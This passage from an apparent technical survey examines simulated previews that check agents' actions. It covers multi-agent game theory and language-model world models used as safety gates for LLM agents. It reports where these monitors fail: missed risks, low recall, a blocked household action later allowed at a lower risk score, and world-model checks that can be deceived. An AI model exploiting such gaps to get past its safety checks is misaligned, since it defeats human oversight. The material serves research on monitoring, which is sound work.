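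**Upper bounds** also work if they account for the number of actions. The 3/n rule gives 95% confidence for one action chosen in advance. To be 95% confident about all ten, A can require 99.5% confidence for each, which raises the bound for a merge with no crashes from about 3/n to 5.3/n. With 100 rollouts per merge, even a merge with no crashes has a bound of about 5.3%, so none could pass the 3% threshold. A would need at least 177 rollouts per merge, all of them harmless.

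Neither remedy helps if the model is wrong. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of missing the danger in each of ten merges, independently, and predicts zero risk when it does. The chance that it misses the danger in at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%, and a planner that minimizes predicted risk will then choose one of those merges. Fresh rollouts come from the same model, so they also show no crashes, and the upper bound falls as these harmless rollouts accumulate. Considering more actions makes the problem worse, because the model may miss the danger in any of them.

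Using several models can help. If a second model has the same 10% chance of overlooking each danger, independently of the first, and A uses the higher of the two estimates, the chance that both overlook the danger in a given merge is 1%. Over ten merges, the chance of this happening at least once is about 10%, compared with 65% for a single model. A similar argument supports keeping the gate separate from the planner, which *Towards Safe World Models* notes is important when the planner and the world model share an error.

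The benefit of a second model depends on the two models making different mistakes. Two simulators trained on the same recordings can disagree about a particular merge, as CATK and TrajTok did on the ramp, and the disagreement is a useful warning. But if the recordings leave out the eye contact drivers made before merging, both simulators will underestimate the risk in the same way. A second model can reveal that error only if it uses another source of information about B, such as merges at randomly chosen moments.

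## When the others change their policies or run previews of their own

A preview assumes that the other agents' policies stay fixed, which works even for a responsive policy such as tit-for-tat. It fails if the others adopt new policies because of how the checked agent behaves. It can also fail if they run their own previews at the same time.

### Drivers who learn the rule

Suppose drivers in the next lane sometimes think about cutting in front of A. A driver who cuts in gains 1 point if A gives way and loses 9 if it doesn't, because both cars then have to brake hard. If A gives way with probability p, cutting in is worth

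p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

so it pays only if p is above 0.9. At present A gives way 80% of the time. The regular drivers on this road have learned to stay where they are, apart from 2% who misjudge the situation.

Suppose a software update makes A give way every time. A preview that uses the drivers' current policies shows the same 2% cutting in, with fewer near misses. But once drivers notice the change, cutting in is worth 1 point every time, and most of them will probably start doing it. A becomes slower, and each cut-in carries some risk that the preview left out. The numbers are invented, and how far real drivers would exploit such a car is an open question, but they have an incentive to do so as soon as they can recognise the car.

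Each preview of a single action may still be correct. When a driver has already started to cut in, giving way is the safest thing A can do. The harm comes from the rule behind all of A's decisions, and a gate that checks one action at a time never tests it.

### What the others know when they choose

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of intervention. A post-policy intervention changes something after the agents have chosen their policies, so the policies stay the same. Agents know about a pre-policy intervention when they choose, so they may choose differently. To predict the result of a post-policy intervention, one solves the original game and then makes the change. For a pre-policy intervention, one makes the change first and then solves the new game. The distinction depends on what the agents know, so a change made before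 an agent chooses its policy still counts as post-policy for that agent if it doesn't know about the change.

Their example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. The firm can see whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is lazy. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

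This game has several Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. In one of them, no worker goes to university and the firm hires everybody without a degree. The firm never meets a graduate, so a rule of rejecting all graduates does not lower its payoff. Now suppose something forces the worker to go to university.

- If the firm doesn't know, it keeps its rule and rejects the worker, who has paid an average of 1.5 for university and gets −1.5.
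- If the firm knows before it sets its rule, it can work out that half of all graduates are hard-working. Hiring them earns it 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average and rejecting them earns −0.5, so it hires them, and the worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

In the other equilibria the firm already hires graduates, so the worker gets 3.5 even if the firm doesn't know. The post-policy answer therefore depends on the equilibrium, and Hammond and colleagues report both −1.5 and 3.5. The pre-policy answer is 3.5 in every case.

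Previewing one merge is a post-policy question because B's driver has no time to adopt a new policy, while previewing a software update for a whole fleet is a pre-policy question, at least after the first few weeks. Many real cases fall in between, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to agents who each know about only some of the changes. For example, commuters may have learned A's new rule while visitors haven't. If 60% of the drivers beside A are commuters who now always cut in, and the other 40% are visitors, of whom 2% still cut in by mistake, the preview should use a cut-in probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 60.8%.

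### Forecasting behaviour under new rules

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relationships in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new economic policy, because people made the recorded decisions under the old policy. Economists often respond by estimating what people want, assuming the new policy won't change it, and then working out what people would do under that policy.

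To forecast how people will behave under new rules, the analyst infers their preferences by assuming that each person was responding as well as possible to everyone else, then computes the equilibrium under the new rules and assumes that there is only one. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) relaxes these strong assumptions. It requires only that each person come within a small amount ε of the best response, under both the old rules and the new ones. Many forecasts then fit the data, and the method looks for the best and the worst of them.

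The range can be wide. In one of their tests, the data come from two-bidder auctions in which the winner pays their own bid, and the analyst wants to know what the seller would earn if the winner paid the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder in the new auction bids Δ less than the item is worth to them, and the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The bidder loses money only when the rival's bid falls between their bid and the item's value to them, so the mistake costs them Δ²/2 on average. But if both bidders do this, the seller's revenue falls by about Δ. With ε = 0.01, Δ can be as large as √0.02 ≈ 0.14, while the expected revenue is only 1/3. Mistakes that cost each bidder 0.01 can therefore cost the seller about 40% of the revenue, before counting any error in the inferred preferences. So a preview that assumes perfect rationality can be far off even when the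 agents are nearly rational.

Sometimes the data also fit more than one set of preferences. Peysakhovich and colleagues show this with a school assignment system that gives as many students as possible their first choice. Three students all prefer school A to B and B to C, but some list B first to avoid ending up at C. Students who actually prefer B could submit the same lists. If the city changed to a system in which students always do best by listing their true preferences, truthfulness might rise by 26% or not at all, even with ε = 0. Similarly, a driver beside agent A who has never cut in may be patient, or may just expect A not to yield.

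Computing the exact range is NP-hard, so it's probably infeasible for large problems. In the approximate method, simulated participants respond to one another over many rounds, and they may never settle. If they do, the method guarantees only that no participant could make the outcome more extreme by changing alone, so the true worst case may lie outside the reported range.

Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Should I tear down this wall?*, made no assumptions about the players' rationality. They trained a neural network on recorded games to predict each player's future rewards from the current state. To evaluate an untried change, such as removing a wall, they edited a copy of the state and compared the network's predictions for the original and edited states. The method doesn't simulate the players' responses step by step. They used a simulator only to test the method's choices.

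In one of the games, players collect apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. When the place to add a wall was chosen by running the true simulator four times for each option, the players' total reward rose by 71 points, from an average of 585. Adding walls at random lowered it slightly. In some tasks, choosing with the network worked better than choosing with the simulator, probably because four runs are too few to compare that many options reliably.

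Kramár and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method does not address how players might change their policies in response. Their tests could not have revealed the problem, because the players kept the policies they had learned before the walls changed. With more experience of the new layout, a player who had lost a wall might learn to strip the apples before a neighbour could take them, so a change that helped in the test could end up doing harm.

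### Two sellers with the same idea

Suppose a market can absorb 100 units in an hour without a damaging fall in price, and two sellers hold 80 units each. Neither normally sells at this hour, so each previews a sale of 80 units on the assumption that the other will do nothing, finds that it is safe, and sells. Together they sell 160. Each had an accurate model of the other's past behaviour but didn't account for the other considering the same sale.

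If each seller instead expects the other to sell 80, neither sells, and the capacity goes unused. Two identical programs with the same information will make the same choice, so each is wrong about the other whether it expects a sale or not. They can make their forecasts accurate by choosing at random. If each gate accepts a 5% risk, each seller can sell in one hour out of twenty. They then overload the market in only 0.25% of hours, but at least one of them sells in only 9.75%.

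The same difficulty arises in computing. Hammar and Li (2026), in *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout*, study online services that run on many copies of the same server software. Each copy has an agent that decides when to restart it after a suspected fault. A single restart may be harmless, but having too many copies faulty or restarting at once will disrupt the service.

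### Deciding one agent at a time

*Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) gives a minimal version of the problem, in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The cost is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if they choose differently. For the sellers, 0 could mean waiting and 1 selling.

Normally both agents choose 0, at a cost of 1. Each then previews a switch to 1, assumes the other will stay at 0, and expects the cost to fall to 0. Both switch, and the cost rises to 2, which is worse than if neither had run a preview.

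Bertsekas's remedy is for the agents to decide in order. The first agent chooses its best action assuming that all the others will follow their usual policy, which he calls the base policy. The second agent learns what the first chose and picks its best action, assuming that every agent after it will follow the base policy, and so on. In the example, the first agent switches to 1, the second stays at 0, and the cost is 0.

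This procedure never does worse on average than the base policy, provided that the previews are accurate. Let Q(a₁, a₂) be the expected total cost if the two agents take actions a₁ and a₂ now and follow the base policy afterwards. If b₁ and b₂ are the base policy's actions and c₁ and c₂ are the ones the agents choose, then

Q(b₁, b₂) ≥ Q(c₁, b₂) ≥ Q(c₁, c₂)

The first inequality holds because agent 1 could have kept b₁, and the second because agent 2 knew c₁ and could have kept b₂. By the same argument, applied backwards from the last step, deciding in order at later steps can't raise the cost either. When the agents decide separately, agent 2 instead compares Q(b₁, c₂) with Q(b₁, b₂), and neither value applies once agent 1 has switched to c₁.

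Deciding in order also takes far fewer previews than previewing every joint action. With ten agents and five options each, it takes 50 previews instead of 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million.

Bertsekas illustrates the method with two spiders hunting two motionless flies along a line, where each spider moves one place left or right at every step. The base policy sends each spider towards the nearest fly. The positions here are chosen for easy arithmetic, with flies at 0 and 11 and both spiders at 6. Under the base policy, both spiders go right, catch the fly at 11 after 5 steps, and then walk 11 steps back to the other fly, for a total of 16 steps. If they decide in order, spider 1 finds that going left would end the hunt in 6 steps, because spider 2 will catch the fly on the right anyway. Spider 2 knows that spider 1 is going left, so it goes right, and they finish in 6 steps, the fastest possible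 time.

If the spiders preview separately, each expects the other to go right, so both go left. From position 5, the fly on the left is nearest. Each now expects the other to keep going left, so both turn right and return to 6. They repeat this forever and never catch a fly, although every preview predicts that the hunt will end in 6 steps.

The agents are only guaranteed to do no worse than under their base policies, and they may get stuck if an improvement requires several of them to change at once. Suppose seller 1 always sells and seller 2 never does, although seller 2's goods are worth twice as much. The sellers would lose a sale if only seller 1 changed and overload the market if only seller 2 did, so each keeps its base action. Bertsekas thinks such base policies are unlikely in practice.

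The guarantee also applies to a cost that all the agents share. For example, two rival sellers both want to avoid a price crash, but each would rather be the one who sells, so they have to agree beforehand on who decides first.

### What coordination costs

Deciding in order requires every agent to know the current state and the choices of the agents before it. It also takes time. If ten agents each need 0.2 seconds for a preview, the last one can't start for 1.8 seconds, which is too long for merging cars. Bertsekas suggests coordinating only within groups of agents that strongly affect one another, such as those close together, and letting the groups work in parallel.

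The order in which the agents' actions are optimised can also affect the result. In *Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP*, Bhattacharya, Badyal and colleagues (2020) simulated up to ten robots repairing a network of 32 locations. Choosing a good order at each step gave modest but consistent improvements over a fixed order, though with ten robots it takes 55 separate optimisations per step instead of 10. The researchers also tested robots that could not always communicate, and note that the guarantee of improvement no longer holds then.

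Hammar and Li avoid the waiting by giving each agent information, computed in advance, about what the others are likely to choose, so that all of them can decide at the same time. Their method handled systems with up to 70 copies of the server software and cost less than the restart policies in current use. In exchange, the guarantee is approximate and holds only under certain conditions. This makes sense, because an agent that mispredicts the others is in the same position as the two sellers.

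Agents can also share their plans in advance. The sellers could reserve part of the 100 units before selling, and each preview would include the other's reservation. But a seller who reserves 80 units and sells 10 has needlessly kept 70 from the other, and a seller who wants less competition may reserve too many deliberately. The multi-agent shield described earlier avoids these problems because one program controls all its robots.

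### Working out what the others will conclude

If agents can't communicate, each can try to predict what the others will decide. One method is iterated best response, in which a program starts with a guess about everyone's actions and repeatedly replaces each action with the best response to the others. If a full round of replacements changes nothing, the program has found a Nash equilibrium.

The process may not settle. Suppose each seller can sell any amount up to 80, so each seller's best response is to sell as much as the other leaves room for. The table shows what happens if the program updates both sellers at once, moving them either all the way or halfway to their best responses.

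| Round | Each seller's amount, full step | Each seller's amount, half step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 |

With full steps, the amounts alternate between 80 and 20 forever, but with half steps they settle at 50 each, which exactly fills the market. They also settle if the sellers update one at a time, but whichever seller goes first sells 80 and the other sells 20. Any split of the 100 units that gives neither seller more than 80 is an equilibrium, so finding one doesn't reveal which one the other seller has in mind.

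In some games, no fixed choice is stable. Suppose a thief picks one of two doors and a guard picks one to watch. The thief always wants the unwatched door and the guard always wants the thief's door, so each keeps switching in response to the other. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of all previous rounds instead of just the last one, and this method finds the equilibrium. But Peysakhovich and colleagues note that it can cycle in other games.

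Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, use iterated best response to plan a car's path. Their planner considers 128 paths for the ego vehicle and five predicted paths for each vehicle around it, all 4 seconds long. In each round, it scores every path for progress, comfort and distance from the other vehicles' likely paths, and then updates the path's weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(confidence × score)

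A good response gains weight, but the alternatives keep some. The planner runs ten rounds instead of continuing until the weights settle. The confidence for another vehicle depends on whether the game's forecasts have matched its real movements better than the original predictions did. If they haven't, the planner adjusts that vehicle's forecast less and drives more cautiously.

On a random set of driving scenarios, the planner's score rose from 61.9 before the first round to 89.9 after it and 90.9 after the tenth. Before the first round, all the ego vehicle's paths have equal weight and the planner ends up with a very cautious one, which explains the low starting score and most of the gain. The nine further rounds of responses added only one point, and all ten increased the computing time from 172 to 257 milliseconds. The collision score, where higher is safer, fell from 99.3 to 98.0 after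 the first round and then recovered to 98.9.

A better test is to compare the new planner with an earlier one that chooses from the same kind of paths but assumes that the other vehicles keep a constant velocity. With learned traffic, the new planner scored 70.0 in 30 lane-change scenarios, compared with 63.4 for the earlier one, but 86.5 in the random scenarios, compared with 89.5. Modelling how the vehicles respond to one another therefore seems to help where they interact a lot and slightly lower the score elsewhere.

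The planner always updates the ego vehicle first. If A and B both used it, each could predict that the other would give way. The sellers have the same problem if each one's program puts its own seller first. Each then expects to sell 80 and leave 20 for the other, so together they again sell 160. The tests by Distelzweig and colleagues don't cover this case, because only one car in each scenario uses the planner. Two real cars could correct the mistake by planning again as they move, but if both detect it at the same moment, they may both brake and then both set off again. Rules of the road that give priority to the car already in the lane prevent this by fixing the order in advance.

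## Previews by and among language-model agents

Driving planners predict positions and speeds. For an agent that runs commands, edits files or sends messages, a language model can predict what would follow from a proposed action, because the agent acts through text and mostly gets its results as text. Several recent safety checks use such predictions, but researchers have mostly tested them where the checked agent is the only decision-maker. In the most direct test with several decision-makers, language models learned the rules of the shared environment well but predicted the other players badly.

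### A language model as the simulator

A language world model receives a description of the environment, the history of actions and results so far, and a proposed action. It then writes what the agent would observe next. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) expresses this as

o′ ~ p(o′ | d, h, a)

where d is the description, h the history, a the proposed action and o′ the predicted observation. For a longer rollout, the program adds the prediction to the history, and the agent chooses its next action as if it had really seen that result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a single model for seven kinds of environment, including web search, command lines and Android apps. If an agent proposes to run a Python script, for example, the model may have to work out from the size of the arrays that the computer will run out of memory, and then write the error message.

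The predicted text can leave out what matters for safety. A command that deletes a file often prints nothing, so a model could predict the output perfectly without revealing the loss. A safety check therefore needs to predict the changed state or the risk, as well as the output.

The formula also has no term for anyone else's action. If a colleague edits the same document, the edit appears only as part of the environment's response. Most world models represent other agents this way, according to *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026). This can work in principle, because a forecast that averages over the other agents' policies needs only the checked agent's action as input. But the model must then learn how the others behave from the results alone, and *MetaMind* (2026) points out that the same observed change can fit several explanations of who caused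 it.

### Guardrails with one decision-maker

DreamGuard, the check by Lin and colleagues, predicts a compressed version of the next state as numbers rather than text. A language model encodes the agent's actions and observations, and a small network computes one score for immediate harm and another for risk that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link, and each step would look routine by itself. Lin and colleagues use safe runs to set the alarm thresholds so that only a chosen share of those runs would trigger an alarm.

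A DreamGuard check takes about 25 milliseconds on average, much faster than querying a large language model. On a benchmark of slowly accumulating risk, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. These percentages fit a test set of about 27 runs of each kind, so the 3.7% is probably a single false alarm. With the same thresholds on a different benchmark, it flagged 76.9% of unsafe runs and 29.4% of safe ones. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, the safety rate was 72.92%, and the agent kept 90.38% of its usefulness on its tasks. The prediction step seems to help. On one benchmark, scoring the current state instead of the predicted one raised false alarms from 9.8% to 25.4% and caught slightly fewer unsafe runs.

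DreamGuard's set-up has one agent and an environment, so these results don't show whether it can predict another person's reaction. Even with one decision-maker, it is unclear how much an agent gains from predictions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three designs:

- With no prediction, the agent acts directly.
- With optional prediction, the agent can ask a world model about a proposed action, but decides for itself what to do with the answer.
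- With blocking prediction, a gate checks each eligible action, sends rejected ones back with an explanation, and checks the agent's revised action again.

In the main comparison, the same language model both acted and predicted. The table gives results on digital office tasks with rules about tools, resources and private information. The safety score measures how well the agent followed those rules, and the completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

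| Model | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: blocking | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

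Blocking made all four models safer on these tasks, but two of them completed noticeably less. Optional prediction made two models slightly less safe. Agents that asked for a prediction usually changed their next action, but the change turned an unsafe action into a safe one in at most 20% of cases.

The results were less encouraging in simulated household tasks. With blocking, Gemini completed 33.0% of tasks safely, up from 20.4%, but the other three models completed fewer, in some cases only slightly. Some of these differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the prediction tool in these tasks, yet it completed 27.5% safely without the tool available and 22.0% with it. Either the tool's presence changed the model's behaviour, or results can vary by five points between runs.

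Blocking also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as no prediction in the office tasks, and about 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. Much of the increase came from repeated checks and revisions.

### How reliable and how useful the predictions are

Zhao and colleagues also tested how well seven prediction models could identify which later actions in recorded runs would break a safety rule. The models predicted up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and three in the household tasks. Several had high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions, especially after the first one. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate, but its recall, the share of risky actions it catches, is zero. Recall and the number of false alarms are therefore better measures for a gate.

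To predict several actions ahead, a model must also predict what the checked agent will do next. The test compares each prediction with the recorded run, so a model that can recognize the danger of an action may still miss the risk because it predicted that the agent would do something else.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations in the blocking gate's feedback with irrelevant text. With Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered completion from 82.4 to 71.9. In this version, the gate kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky, so it could still block the right actions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist when the predictions are corrupted. The result is good evidence that the explanations weren't responsible for all of the safety gain, but it doesn't show that a gate works without correct predictions.

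They also reversed the risk judgement, so that the gate tended to block safe actions and allow dangerous ones. Safety rose to 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7. With Gemini, the reversed gate scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

When the gate ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment instead of predicting its result, Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen's stayed about the same, at 84.7. Agents still broke rules, because testing one action at a time can miss harm that depends on a later step.

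In one household run, the agent proposed pouring water from a kettle beside a live power strip. A gate blocked this and advised switching the strip off first, but the simulator had no switch for it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed it. The strip was still live, and the run failed its safety check.

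Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, warn that a world model used as a check can itself be deceived.

Some of the office tasks in Zhao and colleagues' study involve several roles, but the study doesn't measure whether the predictions account for how another agent would respond. Measuring this requires a test that can separate mistakes about the other agents from mistakes about the environment.

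### What the others do and what the world then does

Ni and colleagues designed their Diplomacy and Polymarket tests to make this separation. They collected 33,279 online Diplomacy games played without negotiation and replayed them with a rules engine, a program that works out the result of any set of orders. They kept the 99.7% of games that the engine reproduced exactly. The engine can therefore compute the results of orders that nobody gave.

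Polymarket has no such engine, because the trading records don't include the offers waiting to be filled. Ni and colleagues used 79 million orders from 4,176 betting markets and had models predict prices an hour ahead. In most of these tests, the checked agent is a trader who has just placed an order worth at least a tenth of the previous day's trading.

They split the forecast into two parts:

P(o′ | h, aᵢ) = Σ P(a₋ᵢ | h, aᵢ) × P(o′ | h, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

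This is the same average over the others' actions as in the stochastic game, with the history h in place of the state. P(a₋ᵢ | h, aᵢ) describes how the other agents act, and P(o′ | h, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) describes how the environment then responds. A model needs both distributions unless it receives the others' recorded actions, in which case it needs only the second.

Unlike the earlier formula, this one also uses aᵢ to forecast the others' actions, so it gives a conditional prediction rather than the effect of an intervention. In Diplomacy, players write their orders in secret, so a preview of one phase should leave aᵢ out of the forecast of the others' orders. On Polymarket, other traders can respond within the hour, so the preview has to include their responses.

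The Polymarket test may also leak part of the answer. The model receives all the orders the trader placed during the hour, and the same trader ordered again after 45% of the large orders. A trader may buy more because the price has moved, so the later orders can be evidence of the movement the model has to predict. The 60.2% accuracy without the other traders' orders may therefore be too high.

### Learning the rules without learning the players

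Ni and colleagues tested two GPT-6 models without extra training and fine-tuned two smaller Qwen3 models on 20,000 examples per environment. Qwen3-8B's fall from 65.1% to 20.8% in Diplomacy, mentioned earlier, is an average over very different phases. When players were only retreating, or adding and removing units, the model predicted the whole next board correctly in every case with everyone's orders and in 40.0% of cases with one player's. In movement phases, where the armies fight, the figures were 30.8% and 1.8%. In those phases, applying the checked agent's orders and assuming that everyone else did nothing was right 1.9% of the time, and no language model given only that agent's orders did better.

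Training Qwen3-8B on 320,000 examples raised its overall accuracy to 93.8% when it was given every player's orders, but only to 24.4% when it was given one player's. In movement phases, its accuracy without the other players' orders was still only 1.9%. Giving models up to ten earlier phases of the game did not raise that figure above 2%. In a separate test on games with negotiation, giving a fine-tuned model the messages that the checked agent had sent and received made no real difference. More training data clearly helped the models learn how the game works, but it helped them much less in predicting the players.

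The 1.8% figure still understates how well the models predict people. DipNet, a program trained to imitate human Diplomacy players, predicted 45.9% of the other players' orders correctly. If there were 20 such orders and each prediction were independently right at that rate, DipNet would get all 20 right about once in six million attempts. When the engine carried out DipNet's predicted orders, the whole board was correct in 0.1% of movement phases, a smaller share than when the engine had everyone else do nothing. Qwen3-8B predicted 30.7% of the orders correctly, compared with 22.6% for always guessing each unit's most common order, so it had learned something about the players.

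A preview only has to estimate the probability that an action leads to harm, and that estimate could be accurate even if no single board is likely. The Diplomacy test doesn't measure that accuracy, because each model gives one predicted board instead of a range of boards with probabilities. A driving preview that uses only B's most likely reaction has the same weakness.

On Polymarket, how much it helped to know the other agents' orders depended on what the checked agent did. Knowing them raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy in predicting the direction of the price by about 22 percentage points in hours when the checked agent did nothing, but by only about one point when the agent placed a large order. This fits the earlier explanation that a trader's large order can move the price by itself.

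### Orders that nobody gave

Ni and colleagues tested changed actions in 504 movement phases by replacing one player's orders with alternatives, such as random legal orders or an order for every unit to stay where it was. A model predicted the board after the original orders and after the changed ones. They compared the difference between its two predictions with the true difference, which the engine computed. The engine kept the other players' orders the same, which is correct for a single phase because those players had already chosen their orders in secret.

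When the change had no effect on the true board, Qwen3-8B still predicted an effect 59.6% of the time if it had only the checked agent's orders, and 29.4% of the time if it also had everyone else's.

This is probably because the model has to predict the others' orders and doesn't always predict the same ones. Suppose France changes an order that makes no difference. If Germany attacks in one prediction and stays put in the other, the effect of Germany's attack looks like an effect of France's order. Repeating the predictions doesn't average out this error, as it would the noise between two rollouts with unrelated random numbers, because the fine-tuned model gives the same answer each time for the same input.

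A preview of one Diplomacy phase can draw several possible sets of orders for the other players and test both the original and the changed action against each set, much as rollouts can share random draws. The other players then don't appear to respond to an order they haven't seen, though the comparison could still be wrong if the sets are unrealistic.

The GPT-6 models did worse when they had everyone's orders. GPT-6-Sol predicted a nonexistent effect in 40.4% of cases without the orders and 83.3% with them, partly because it answered identical questions differently. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, it predicted the same changes every time in only three of 17 sets of repeated questions. Before a program uses such a model to compare two actions, it should therefore check how much the model's predictions vary for the same action.

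On Polymarket, too, a model that forecast recorded events well could still predict the effects of changed actions poorly. Qwen3-8B predicted the direction of the recorded price correctly more often than GPT-6-Luna (60.2% vs. 46.1%). But when the researchers reversed the trader's orders, Qwen3-8B predicted a price response in the expected direction in only 52.3% of cases, compared with 93.6% for GPT-6-Luna. The expected direction comes from average price movements in the records, so it is only a rough guide to what the changed order would have done. Still, the result fits the pattern in driving, where the predictor with the best score on recordings may not be the best for a preview.

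### Plans that succeed only in the model

Mistakes about the other players accumulate when the model builds on its own predictions. Ni and colleagues ran 500 rollouts of five phases and scored the final boards from 0 to 100, giving partial credit for correctly placed units. When Qwen3-8B was given everyone's orders, it scored 94.1 building on its own predictions and 97.9 receiving the true board before each step. When it was given only the checked agent's orders, those scores fell to 55.4 and 86.5.

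On Polymarket, the fine-tuned models predicted the price 24 hours ahead more accurately in a single forecast than in 24 hourly steps, even though the step-by-step version received the latest trading activity each hour. A single forecast avoids building on its own errors, but it doesn't show how the other agents respond along the way.

The next test is closer to what a gate would do. An agent played Diplomacy against six copies of DipNet, and succeeded if it finished ten phases with at least as many supply centres, the places players compete to control, as it had at the start. It succeeded in 65.0% of games played directly in the engine. It then played the same games inside each language model's simulation, and the researchers replayed its orders in the engine to check whether the plan worked there.

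| Model and information | Success inside the model | Success of the same plan in the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, everyone's orders | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, own orders only | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol, everyone's orders | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol, own orders only | 83.6% | 39.8% |

When it wasn't given the others' orders, Qwen3-8B predicted that 17.2% of the plans would fail, but 57.8% did. A gate that allowed up to a 20% risk of failure would therefore accept a typical plan from this test. Ni and colleagues don't isolate the cause of this underestimate, but the opponents in the model's predictions may attack less effectively than DipNet does.

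The replays make the plans look somewhat worse than they would be in practice, because the agent had to follow its planned orders even after the real board diverged from the predicted one, and any order that had become illegal had no effect. An agent that ran a new preview in each phase could correct some of these mistakes. That wouldn't make the original predictions more accurate, though, and they were supposed to show whether the plan would work as written.

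The same weakness appears when an agent chooses among several actions. In each movement phase, the agent proposed up to ten sets of orders and picked the one with the best predicted board. A Qwen3-1.7B model trained on 320,000 examples helped the agent gain nearly as many supply centres as the engine did when the model was given the opponents' real orders, but it gave almost no help when given only the agent's orders. As the number of candidates rose to as many as 32, the predicted gain of the chosen orders kept growing but the real gain didn't, which is the selection effect described earlier.

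Like the biased scores in *CRAFT*, these models can still be useful for training even when they aren't reliable enough to approve an action. A policy trained on 1,000 real games succeeded in 47.5% of its test games. Adding 1,000 model-generated games raised this to 53.5%, about the same as the 54.0% from 2,000 real games. With 200 test games, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the generated games seem to have helped.

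The study is limited to one board game and one market, and the engine could verify changed actions only in the game. The models didn't receive the map or a list of legal orders, and the GPT-6 models ran with low reasoning effort, so a better set-up might produce better forecasts. In the tests of plans and choices, the opponents followed a fixed policy that always gave the same orders in the same position, so they responded to the agent's moves but never learned from them. People, or agents that learn during play, could be harder to predict.

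### Predicting another language model

Ni and colleagues' opponents were people in the recorded games and DipNet in the agent tests, so their results don't directly show how well one language model predicts another. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) tests this more directly. Language-model planners predicted what a partner in a shared physical environment would do next, with or without information about the partner's state and the objects it knew of. Both kinds of information improved predictions of the type of action much more than predictions of which object the partner would use.

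For a safety check, this distinction matters a lot. Predicting that another agent will delete a file is of little use if the preview gets the wrong file. The two errors also multiply. If a model predicts the type of action correctly 80% of the time and then names the right object in half of those cases, it gets the whole action right only 40% of the time. (These percentages are invented.)

The planners that were best at the task were not necessarily the best at predicting their partners. The paper suggests that some planners predict a partner by working out what they would do themselves with the same information. If so, this method should work best when both agents run on the same language model and have similar instructions, and it could fail without warning when they don't.

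Good results in a game also don't prove that an agent has understood its opponent. The agent might win by spotting that its opponent usually picks the same option, and then fail as soon as the opponent adapts. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tests for this understanding with repeated rounds of a game much like the thief and guard example. The opponent is a program, so the researchers know how likely it is to choose each option and what it predicts the language model will do. They can compare the language model's predictions with the true values instead of just counting wins.

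Predictions can improve when the model describes the opponent in a separate step. In *SOM* (2026), a language model builds and updates an explicit account of what influences the opponent's choices, then uses it to predict the next one. The paper reports better predictions and decisions in several games. However, the influences are inferred from observed play and, as the paper notes, may not be the real causes of the opponent's behaviour. The account could therefore fail in a preview for the same reason as a driving model trained on recorded merges.

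Language models' decisions seem regular enough to predict in some settings. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a single hidden belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the model's other answers and decisions. For highly capable models, this explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in three subject areas. But the predictor was a statistical model fitted to many of the models' responses, and the test didn't involve agents responding to one another. An agent that meets an unfamiliar language model has much less evidence for predicting its behavior, unless it can ask questions or observe the other agent before acting.
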